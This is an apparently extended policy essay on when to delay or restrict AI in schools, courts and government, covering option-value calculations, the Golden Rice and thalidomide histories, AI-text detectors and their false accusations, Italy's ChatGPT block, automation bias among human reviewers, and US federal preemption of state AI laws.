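Suppose a school system is considering an AI program that it would use for ten years. The program has a 90 percent chance of bringing a benefit of 100. It also has a 10 percent chance of causing a loss of 200, because the schools cannot go back once they have reorganized around it. Waiting a year shrinks both the benefit and the loss by 10 percent, since the schools would use the program for only nine years.

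| Choice | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt now | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 200 | 70 |
| Wait, learn the truth, and adopt only a good program | 0.9 × 90 | 81 |
| Wait, learn nothing, and adopt anyway | 0.9 × 90 − 0.1 × 180 | 63 |
| Adopt now, with the loss limited to 50 | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50 | 85 |

Delay alone lowers the value by 7, from 70 to 63. The information raises it by 18, from 63 to 81, and this gain is the quasi-option value. Waiting therefore gives a net gain of 11 if it reveals the truth.

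If the schools could drop a bad program early and limit the loss to 50, adopting now would be worth 85, more than waiting. At these odds, waiting is better only if the loss would be greater than 90. Money spent on keeping the decision reversible, for example by making sure teachers can still do the work themselves, can do more good than a ban.

Waiting may also teach nothing. If L is the chance that it reveals the truth, waiting is worth:

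81L + 63(1 − L) = 63 + 18L

With the loss at 200, waiting beats adopting now only if L is greater than 7/18, or about 0.39. If delay shrank the benefit but not the loss, L would have to exceed 0.45. A ban with no study attached has an L close to zero, so in this example it lowers the expected value by about 7. By this reasoning, a shield is justified only if the loss would be hard to reverse and there is a realistic way to learn during the delay.

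The calculation leaves out consent. Parents may value having the year to decide whether they want the program at all, even if no new facts emerge. But a pause by itself produces neither consent nor evidence, so the city would have to ask the parents.

### Whether people learn by waiting or by using

Economists who study AI disagree about how society learns its risks. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that the risks come to light over time, however few sectors use AI. If so, it is best to adopt AI gradually and speed up once a disaster looks unlikely. If governments cannot tax each sector's use of AI according to the harm it might do, it may be best to bar AI from the most harm-prone sectors until the risk is low. Acemoglu and Lensman give chatbots in secondary schools as an example of a change that may be impossible to reverse.

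They also find, surprisingly, that people should often adopt AI more slowly if it improves faster. This is because they assume that more capable AI does more damage when it goes wrong, and because a short delay matters less when the benefits will keep growing quickly for a long time.

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion by assuming that harms show up only when people use the technology. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 10 a year but has a 60 percent chance of also doing 20 a year in damage. Adopting it loses 2 on average in the first year. After that year, people know whether it is harmful. If they can stop using it, they continue only if it is harmless, so the second year gains 4 on average. Adoption therefore gains 2 on average over the two years, even though the AI was more likely to be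 harmful than not. If people could not stop, they would lose 4 on average.

Small trials that use random assignment can detect harm much better than Gans's model implies. In the model, the chance of noticing harm equals the share of society that has adopted AI, which makes small trials look nearly useless. But the New York trial could detect a fairly small effect with AI feedback in only 40 schools.

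The right assumption depends on the harm. A court can test a program on old cases to find out whether it invents precedents before using it on new ones, but that test can't show whether judges who have the program for five years will stop reading the files.

### What the delay of Golden Rice cost

European shoppers lost little when the EU stopped approving genetically modified crops, because they had plenty of other food. The stakes were higher with Golden Rice, which scientists engineered to contain beta-carotene, a substance the body turns into vitamin A. *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014) reports that vitamin A deficiency blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and that more than half of them die within a year of going blind.

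Wesseler and Zilberman estimate that India lost at least 1.42 million years of healthy life because of the delay to Golden Rice between 2002 and 2012. They assumed that the rice would have been ready in 2002, chose a pessimistic scenario for its health effects and discounted future years at 3 percent.

They also used Arrow and Fisher's approach to calculate how much harm a government would have to fear for the delay to make sense. At $500 per year of healthy life, introducing the rice at once was worth about $2.76 billion, minus the feared harm. Waiting was worth about $1.07 billion, assuming the facts would take ten years on average to emerge and had an even chance of being reassuring. The delay therefore made sense only if the Indian government feared at least $1.7 billion in harm.

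About three quarters of the health benefits in this calculation come from preventing blindness and death, so waiting also does irreversible harm. This complicates the argument from quasi-option value (the value of delaying an irreversible decision until more is known), which usually favors caution about a new technology.

The estimate has serious critics. Glenn Stone and Dominic Glover, who study farming in developing countries, argue in The Conversation's *The Philippines has rated Golden Rice safe* that the rice was far from ready in 2002. It contained too little beta-carotene until researchers improved it in 2005, and the first version breeders chose to develop yielded less in field trials. No one had shown that the rice helps children who lack vitamin A. These children often have gut parasites and eat too little fat to absorb beta-carotene. A 2012 trial seemed to show that the rice worked,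 but the children in it ate balanced meals, and the journal retracted the study in 2015 over breaches of research ethics. According to Washington University's *Genetically modified Golden Rice falls short on lifesaving promises*, Stone and Glover found little evidence that activists caused the delay.

Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, replied that experienced breeders had expected the rice by 2002 and that regulation itself slowed the breeding. It made testing several genetic versions side by side very expensive, so breeders worked on them one after another. That may be right, but it doesn't show that the rice would have worked in poor villages. The loss also depends heavily on the starting date. The same method gives a loss of about 0.8 million years if the rice would have been ready in 2007, and none if it would have been ready only in 2012.

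The delay has continued. The Philippines permitted commercial growing of the rice in July 2021, but a court revoked the permit in April 2024, according to PhilRice, the government institute that was growing the rice. Manila Bulletin's *Philippines genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025) reported that the country's Supreme Court was still reviewing the case in December 2025.

Any estimate of what children lose without AI tutors would have the same weakness. Whoever made it would have to assume when a good tutor first existed and that struggling readers would have used it as intended.

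### Drugs that came too early and too late

Delay has also prevented a disaster. In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a German sedative that many pregnant women took for morning sickness. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), thought the company's claims were too good to be true. "This couldn't be the perfect drug with no risk," she recalled in UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*. The company campaigned hard for approval, but she kept asking for more data.

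Meanwhile, doctors in Germany were seeing babies with severely deformed limbs, and in 1961 scientists recognized that the mothers had taken thalidomide, according to Global Health Now. The drug harmed more than 2,500 babies in Germany but only 17 in the United States, as WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) recounts. The United States had more than four times as many births as West Germany, so at the German rate the drug would have harmed over 10,000 American babies. Nearly 20,000 Americans still received the unapproved drug through experimental use, including 624 who were pregnant, according to Scientific American's *Sixty Years Later, and Thalidomide Is Still With Us*.

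Americans learned so much from Frances Kelsey's delay in approving thalidomide because Germans were already taking it. If every country had waited, only better tests could have revealed the harm. A city that keeps AI out of its schools while it watches Houston or Estonia is likewise relying on other people's children. That may be wise, but the children in the places that went first then bear any harm.

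Slow drug approval also harms patients, though nobody can identify which ones. By the early 1990s, critics had complained for two decades that the FDA took too long to approve good drugs. A 1992 law let the agency charge drug companies fees to pay for more staff, and in return required it to meet deadlines. Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues report in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts* that the time to approval fell from 24.2 months to 14.2 between 1991 and 2002, and attribute about two thirds of the fall to this law and its successor.

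*Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimates that the faster reviews saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 life years. It puts the loss from unsafe drugs at no more than 56,000 life years, even if the law was to blame for every drug that companies later withdrew and none of those drugs helped anyone. The gain looks solid on these figures, but the paper calculates it from drug sales and converts the money into life years, rather than counting patients who survived.

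The deadlines caused problems of their own. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, found that approvals piled up just before the deadlines, and that drugs approved in that rush had more safety problems later, including withdrawals and severe warnings. They suspect that officials skimped on the last stage of review, when they should have worked out warnings and ways to manage the risks. The same could happen with a shield that expires on a fixed date. If New York's coalition is still arguing a week before its report is due, it may settle the details of classroom use badly or not at all.

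### The people who bear the cost

A one-year delay does the most harm to people already waiting for a service, such as the parties to India's 50 million pending court cases. A tenant whose case drags on until 2031 will probably never know that software could have helped the judge finish it in 2028, so he has no reason to complain about the shield.

People with money can often pay to avoid the delay. If a city keeps AI tutors out of its schools, some parents will hire a human tutor, while others can't afford one. If courts stay slow, two companies can take their dispute to a private arbitrator who uses AI, but someone fighting an eviction has to wait for the judge. This also weakens the pressure for change, because the people with the most influence no longer face the delay.

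A ban on AI verdicts in criminal trials is fairer in this respect, since no defendant can pay for a private trial. Where some people can buy a substitute, the government could provide one to those who can't afford it. If tutoring costs $1,500 a student, New York could give human tutors to 50,000 struggling readers for $75 million a year, less than 0.2 percent of its school budget. The children would still have been tutored even if AI tutors turned out to be useless.

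Shields also protect jobs, which costs money. Suppose a court employs 50 people at $60,000 each to transcribe hearings, and software could do the work equally well for $200,000 a year. Keeping the software out would cost the court an extra $2.8 million a year, enough to pay about a dozen more judges. The shield helps the transcribers while it lasts, but it may hurt the youngest of them later. A woman who joins at 22 because the job looks safe could be 35 when the shield ends, with experience no employer needs. Helping her train for other work would be kinder than encouraging her to rely on a rule that may expire.

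### When a profession writes the rule

Shields protect jobs, so people are reasonably suspicious of professions that ask for them. In 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled against North Carolina's dental board, most of whose members were practicing dentists. Dentists had complained to the board that other businesses were whitening teeth, and most of the dentists who complained were mainly worried about the low prices. The board sent at least 47 letters ordering the businesses to stop. The Court held that a board run by people who compete in the market it regulates can be liable under antitrust law unless the state actively supervises it.

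A bar association that banned AI legal advice would be in a similar position. One useful test is how much the rule burdens the profession itself. If lawyers may use AI to draft a contract in ten minutes but their clients may not get the same draft directly from a chatbot, the rule protects lawyers' fees. New York's ban on grading with AI is more credible because it leaves teachers spending their evenings grading.

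Self-interest doesn't make an argument wrong, and the other side has interests too. Thalidomide's American distributor wanted to sell the drug, and Philipson and colleagues estimate that faster drug reviews earned manufacturers $7 billion to $11 billion. Wesseler and Zilberman point out that groups use politics to protect investments that are at risk, and cite an argument that some environmental groups oppose genetically modified crops because doing so brings in donations.

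Wesseler and Zilberman also explain why opponents raise new doubts just before a decision. In their model, a dollar of feared harm weighs as much as $1.63 of ordinary costs if the facts are ten years away, and $1.94 if they are only a year away, because less is lost by waiting for them. A profession that benefits from a shield could therefore keep it in place by raising a new concern before every renewal vote. That is harder if lawmakers decide in advance what evidence would end the shield.

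### When the shield comes down

Shielding a domain may also make the eventual change larger. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the gap between AI and the old way of working grows for as long as AI improves faster. If AI is 10 percent more productive today and improves by 20 percent a year, while the old method improves by 2 percent, a domain that waits one year will face a gap of 29 percent. After five years, AI will be about two and a half times as productive.

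In the model, a sector can switch overnight at no cost, so a wider gap makes switching more attractive. Real institutions have to retrain people and rewrite rules. A school that adopts AI gradually can correct small mistakes along the way, but one that waits five years may have to introduce AI tutors, grading software and agents in a single summer, possibly during a budget crisis.

Textile quotas show how badly temporary protection can go, because ten years of warning did little to prepare the industries that most needed it. Rich countries had limited clothing imports from poorer ones for decades when they began a ten-year phase-out in 1995. The rules let them keep quotas on 49 percent of the products until the last day, and they left most of the sensitive products until then. When the quotas ended in January 2005, Chinese exports to Europe surged. The EU negotiated new limits within six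 months, and tens of millions of garments piled up at its ports.

Waiting can also let an institution skip a bad stage. Many African countries went straight to mobile phones without running landlines to most homes, and a school that ignored the chatbots of 2023 missed little that is still useful. Tools often become easier to learn as they improve, but teachers still need experience to judge when a tool helps a child, and that takes time to gain. A shielded domain can gain some of this experience by running pilots, and can then open in steps that start well before the shield ends.

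### Whether societies usually regulate too much

Matthew Barnett, a cofounder of the automation company Mechanize, thinks societies tend to regulate technologies too heavily, and says he can hardly name one that is clearly underregulated today. He sees no strong reason to expect AI to be different, so he worries that campaigns for more rules will push regulation further past the right level. Barnett has a financial interest in automation, but the history of nuclear power and supersonic flight gives his view some support. His argument is about AI regulation in general, and it is weaker against a one-year pause in elementary schools than against a permanent ban.

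His critics point to technologies they consider underregulated now, such as research that makes viruses more dangerous. For some other technologies, the rules clearly came late. Oman Observer's *The right way to regulate AI* cites leaded gasoline, which poisoned people, and Freon, a refrigerant that damaged the ozone layer, both invented by Thomas Midgley. Anyone looking only at today's rules would miss such cases, because governments have since banned the products.

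The maker of leaded gasoline suspended sales in May 1925, after several workers who produced the additive had died. A government committee spent about seven months investigating, examined drivers and garage workers, and found no good grounds for a ban. It warned that longer use might still reveal slow damage and asked for further research, which the government did not carry out. Sales resumed in 1926, and the last country to sell leaded gasoline for cars stopped in 2021.

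## Whether the limits can be enforced

A school that bans chatbots loses staff time and lessons to the ban even if its students keep using chatbots at home. Whether a limit is worthwhile therefore depends on how many people obey it.

Leakage is AI use that continues despite a shield because people hide it, get it as part of other software, or move it to another place or device. A shield can also fail without leakage if the official who is supposed to decide signs whatever the software proposes, or if a higher authority cancels the rule.

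### Hidden use and false accusations

Teachers can't see how a student wrote an essay at home, so many schools use detectors, programs that estimate whether AI wrote a text. Even a fairly accurate detector wrongly flags many essays when most students are honest. Suppose that 5 percent of 10,000 essays are AI-written, and that a detector flags 80 percent of those and 1 percent of the rest. It would flag 400 AI-written essays and 95 human-written ones, so about 19 percent of the flagged essays would be human-written. If only 1 percent of the essays were AI-written, the same detector would flag 80 AI-written essays and 99 human-written ones.

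The best detectors now do much better than this on text written without AI. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that one detector, Pangram 4, flagged only 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period. It was weaker at catching AI text in languages other than English, missing about 29 percent. Another detector, Originality.ai, catches more AI text but also wrongly flags more human writing, according to *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026).

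Detectors have much more trouble when a person and an AI have both worked on a text. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini improve the wording of 642 abstracts from academic papers, then tested the originals and the rewrites on two detectors, Pangram and GPTZero. Neither detector flagged any of the 306 originals from 2013 to 2015, years before ChatGPT. But Pangram flagged 64 to 80 percent of the abstracts that Gemini had only polished, and GPTZero flagged 38 to 49 percent.

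Karr and colleagues then put the AI text through Undetectable AI, a program that rewrites text to get it past detectors, and both detectors missed more than 96 percent of it. A student who writes her own essay and asks a chatbot to tidy the English may therefore be more likely to be accused than one who has AI write everything and disguises it. The experiment used published abstracts instead of student essays, and Gemini's edits went beyond correcting grammar, so the rates in a school could be quite different.

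The table applies some of these rates to the same 10,000 essays, of which AI wrote 500.

| Assumption | Correct accusations | False accusations | Share that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector catches 80% and wrongly flags 1% | 400 | 95 | 19% |
| It wrongly flags only 0.01% | 400 | 1 | 0.2% |
| As in the row above, but 1,000 honest students had AI polish their essays, and it flags 64% of them | 400 | 641 | 62% |
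| It wrongly flags 1%, and everyone who cheats disguises the text, so it catches only 4% | 20 | 95 | 83% |

The accusations against the 640 students who polished their essays with AI are false only if their school allows polishing. A ban on all AI use is therefore easier to enforce with a detector than a rule that allows polishing, but it takes a useful tool away from students who are still learning English. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes the same problem in scientific reviewing.

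Schools can cause more false accusations by acting on uncertain results from AI detectors. GPTZero can label a text "mixed" and report low confidence. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that GPTZero's rate of false accusations rises about tenfold if colleges count mixed and less confident results as AI. A student's risk also grows with each essay. At a false accusation rate of 1 percent per essay, an honest student who hands in 20 essays a year has an 18 percent chance of being accused at least once that year, assuming the errors are independent.

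Karr and colleagues recommend treating a detector's result as weak evidence and also looking at drafts, revision histories and the student's explanation. This is fairer but takes teachers more time. If each of the 495 accusations in the first example took an hour to investigate, a school system would need about 12 weeks of one person's full-time work for a single assignment.

Adults hide their use of AI too. In a 2025 survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, more than half of the employees who used AI at work said they concealed it. Almost half admitted using it in ways that broke their employer's policies. The true figures could be higher, because people who hide something from their boss may also hide it from a pollster. Readers often can't tell when a text was written with AI, and detection software can also be wrong.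 *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared two detectors on 1,000 articles and found that they disagreed about 118.

If a court forbids its clerks to use AI, some will probably use it anyway. An approved tool for translation or search would give them one less reason to paste confidential files into a public chatbot, and the court would have a record of what they asked it.

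### What happened when Italy blocked ChatGPT

On April 1, 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT because it saw no legal basis for the mass collection of personal data to train it. The authority lifted the block in late April, after OpenAI responded to its concerns. A shield usually covers many products in one domain rather than one product in a whole country, but the block still shows how people react when they suddenly lose access to a chatbot they rely on.

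Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, studied more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where software developers store and share code. They compared developers in Italy with developers in Austria, France and Spain over the four workdays before the block and the four after it. They assumed that without the block, the Italians' work would have changed in the same way as the other developers' work.

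The block had no significant effect on the overall amount or quality of Italian developers' output. Less experienced developers briefly did a little better. They were about 10 percent more likely to record any work on the first two business days, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Experienced developers resolved somewhat fewer of the bugs and requests on their lists. Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that beginners had been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes, though they can't rule out that it had simply distracted them.

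The often-quoted 50 percent fall in output comes from the first version of the research, Kreitmeir and Raschky's *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023). That version found the fall only in software releases by users who listed an organization, and only for two business days. On an average day, 2.4 percent of those users released anything, so the fall was about 1.2 percentage points. The 2024 version replaces this one. Another study, *Beyond Code* (2025), found that productivity fell by 8.7 percent immediately after the block. The harm from a sudden block is therefore uncertain, and none of these results shows what effect a year without ChatGPT would have had.

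The signs of evasion are clearer. A virtual private network (VPN) can make a user appear to be in another country. Google's index of search interest in VPNs rose by 52 points on a 100-point scale in Italy on the first working day of the block, and averaged about 21 points higher over the week. The number of Italians using hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals where its users are, rose by about 9 percent. These figures don't show how many people got back into ChatGPT, since someone can search for a VPN and never install one.

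Many developers had no need to evade the block, because GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also ran on OpenAI's technology, kept working in their code editors. A ban on a named product can easily leave the same technology available in another product. A rule about a function, such as "no software may suggest a grade," lasts longer, but somebody has to check what each program does. A school district with 40 programs, each updated monthly, would have to check 480 updates a year. It could avoid much of that work by buying only from suppliers that agree to announce new AI features and deliver them switched off.

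Kreitmeir and Raschky point out that many organizations forbid VPNs and Tor on their own computers, so evasion may have happened mostly on private devices and home networks. A court or school can likewise control its own machines, but it has far less control over phones, as Los Angeles has found with its school filter, or over outsiders, as New Orleans found when its police got facial recognition results from a private camera network.

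### The human who signs whatever the AI proposes

Reserving a decision for a human does not limit AI's influence if she always agrees with the software. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system and discount evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error it causes. A judge might accept a wrong recommendation, or she might overlook a problem because the software did not flag it. The second kind is harder to notice because nothing on the screen looks wrong.

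How often people accept wrong AI advice depends on the people and the task. In an experiment with 1,592 members of the American public, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that participants followed wrong AI advice in 9 percent of trials. They rejected correct advice more often than that, so distrust can cause more errors than trust. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes another experiment, in which 2,784 people checking AI suggestions were less likely to correct mistakes when doing so took extra work or when they viewed AI favorably.

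Experts may be harder to mislead. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine tested paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias tested experts on work like their own. But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites research in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer.

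The same work cites a study of judges in Kentucky, who at first adjusted their decisions to a risk tool's recommendations but gradually returned to their old habits. So a human decision-maker may follow the software too closely or gradually ignore it, and if a rule requires only her signature, no one can tell from the signature whether she did either or judged the case carefully.

Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government at the University of Michigan, makes a more serious criticism. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't do the oversight the policies require. He argues that the policies therefore make matters worse by legitimizing faulty systems. An agency can buy software that nobody would trust to decide alone, assign an employee to review its decisions, and call the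 arrangement safe. When something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame the employee.

Time pressure makes the blame especially unfair. Reviewers often have many cases and a tight schedule, according to remarks by Green reported in Hindi (2025). An official with 60 cases in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each, including time to read the recommendation. Yet Spatola (2026) argues in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that requiring a human in the loop is quickly becoming American policymakers' default safeguard.

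Before agencies adopt an algorithm, Green would make them justify using one at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and get approval after public review. This is a demanding standard, and an agency could reasonably reply that its human officials never had to meet it.

A simpler remedy is to ask people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation, which reduces over-reliance, according to the research that *Trusting the Tool* reviews. Courts could build this into their software by keeping the AI's analysis locked until the judge has recorded a provisional view. Explanations from the AI can make over-reliance worse, though they help when checking an answer is much easier than working it out alone.

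This would give up much of the time that AI is supposed to save. The Indian judge whose cases take ten hours each could finish 43 percent more of them if AI halved the time she spends on reading, research and drafting. If she must do the reading and research herself first, and AI halves only the two hours of drafting, she can finish just 11 percent more. Losing that time may be justified for prison sentences but not for parking fines.

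Agencies also need a way to tell whether their reviewers are paying attention. Planting errors is a better test than counting how often reviewers agree with the software, because a reviewer who agrees 99 percent of the time may be careless, or the software may be right that often. Airport security managers already project images of fake weapons onto X-ray screens to see whether staff notice them. A benefits office could likewise add 50 practice files with wrong recommendations to its reviewers' work. Catching 45 would show that the reviewers were finding most of the errors. If they caught only 10, the office should stop describing those decisions as human.

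### When a higher authority overrides the rule

Even if a city or state enforces its limits well, a higher level of government can override them. In the United States, the federal government has been trying to override state AI laws through both Congress and the courts.

Congress has resisted so far. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. Republicans tried again that November, as Quinlan (2025) reports in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. In December, President Trump signed an executive order with several ways to put pressure on states:

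- The Justice Department had to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A Justice Department memo established it in January 2026, with that as its only job.
- The Commerce Department had to publish a list of "onerous" state laws by March 11, 2026. It missed the deadline, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.
- States with laws on that list could lose access to billions of dollars in federal broadband funding, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence.

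The Justice Department has since taken sides in two lawsuits by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In April 2026 it joined xAI's challenge to a Colorado law against discrimination by AI systems. An assistant attorney general said the law would force companies to build "woke DEI ideology" into their products, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court rules on a request to suspend the law, so the lawsuit limited enforcement before any judge had found fault with the law.

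In August the Justice Department backed xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on "nudification," the use of AI to create realistic nude images from ordinary photos, as Constantin (2026) reports in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*. In September a judge refused to suspend the ban, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI has appealed.

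A bipartisan House draft from June 2026 would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A Senate draft reported in September would let the federal government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Democrats will control both chambers from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects differing state laws to survive the change in control, but thinks it could also bring a federal standard.

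Most shields look safer than these disputes suggest. A ban on AI tutors in a state's own schools does not target the development of AI models, so the House draft's three-year limit would probably not apply to it. The executive order also says the federal law it calls for should not override state rules on child safety or on how state governments buy and use AI. A state that tells its own judges what software to use is acting more like an employer than a regulator of the AI industry. Shields that restrict private companies, such as a ban on selling AI companions to children, are more exposed, though a ban like that might qualify as a child safety rule.

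The threat to funding is harder to dismiss because it can work without a court ruling. A state that depends on federal money for rural broadband may drop a law that courts would have upheld.

### Competition between neighbors

A government may also drop a protection because its neighbors don't have it. Suppose two states, A and B, each decide whether to let AI judges hear business disputes. Both value having human judges at 3 and AI judges at 2. But companies like quick verdicts, and their contracts can specify which state's courts will hear a dispute. If only one state offers AI judges, it takes cases and fees worth 2 from the other.

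| | B keeps human judges | B allows AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps human judges** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A allows AI judges** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A does better by allowing AI judges whether B keeps human judges (4 rather than 3) or allows AI judges too (2 rather than 1). The same is true for B, so both allow them and get 2 each, although both would have preferred to keep human judges and get 3 each.

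The result depends on how much business can move. If a state could take only 0.5 from its neighbor by being the only one to allow AI judges, it would get 2.5, less than the 3 it gets by keeping human judges. In this example, competition gives a state reason to drop the limit only if the business it could take is worth more than 1, the amount by which each state prefers human judges.

Criminal courts face little of this pressure because defendants can't choose where to stand trial. Schools face somewhat more, since some families may move or switch to private schools, though few are likely to sell a house over a one-year pause. Competition is strongest in commercial work, where customers can leave at once. An agreement between the states or a federal law setting a minimum for both could solve the problem, though federal power also threatens some shields.

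Fear of competition can also exceed the actual loss. When Italy blocked ChatGPT, developers complained that the block threatened the competitiveness of Italian businesses, but Kreitmeir and Raschky found no significant fall in overall output that week. A government should check whether anyone is leaving before it gives up a shield because of such complaints.

### Which rules are easiest to check

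Rules on official acts, named people and public devices are the easiest to enforce because there is something to inspect. Rules on private thought and preparation are harder to enforce because usually only the finished product can be inspected.

| Rule | What an inspector can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Only an official may reject a ballot | Who rejected it, when and for what reason | How carefully she looked at the signature |
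| No chatbots on school laptops | Settings and network records | Use on a student's own phone |
| No AI while arguing in court | What the lawyer does in front of the judge | How he prepared the night before |
| A judge records her view before seeing the AI's | The times of both entries | Whether she had already asked another chatbot |
| No AI for homework | The finished essay, and drafts if the student kept them | Who thought of the argument |
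| AI may not replace a judge's reasoning | Her written reasons | How she reached them |

More inspections don't help if inspectors can't recognize a violation. Suppose a clerk breaks a rule 40 times a year and an auditor checks 5 percent of her work at random. If the auditor recognizes every violation he checks, he has an 87 percent chance of catching her at least once. If he recognizes only one in ten, his chance falls to 18 percent, and he would have to check half of her work to get back to 87 percent.

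Changing the task is often easier than enforcing a limit on AI use. To find out whether a student can build an argument, a teacher can have her write one by hand in class, or ask her a few questions about the essay she wrote at home. The student may still have used a chatbot to prepare, but she has to understand the argument well enough to reproduce or defend it. Similarly, an official can be asked to explain a decision to the person it affects, which is difficult if she has read only the software's summary.

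Courts could monitor a judge's preparation more closely by recording every search she makes and every document she opens. But a government with access to those records could learn which arguments she had considered and pressure her before she ruled. Judges need some privacy to change their minds, so a rule against letting AI replace their reasoning has to rely mostly on their professional conscience.
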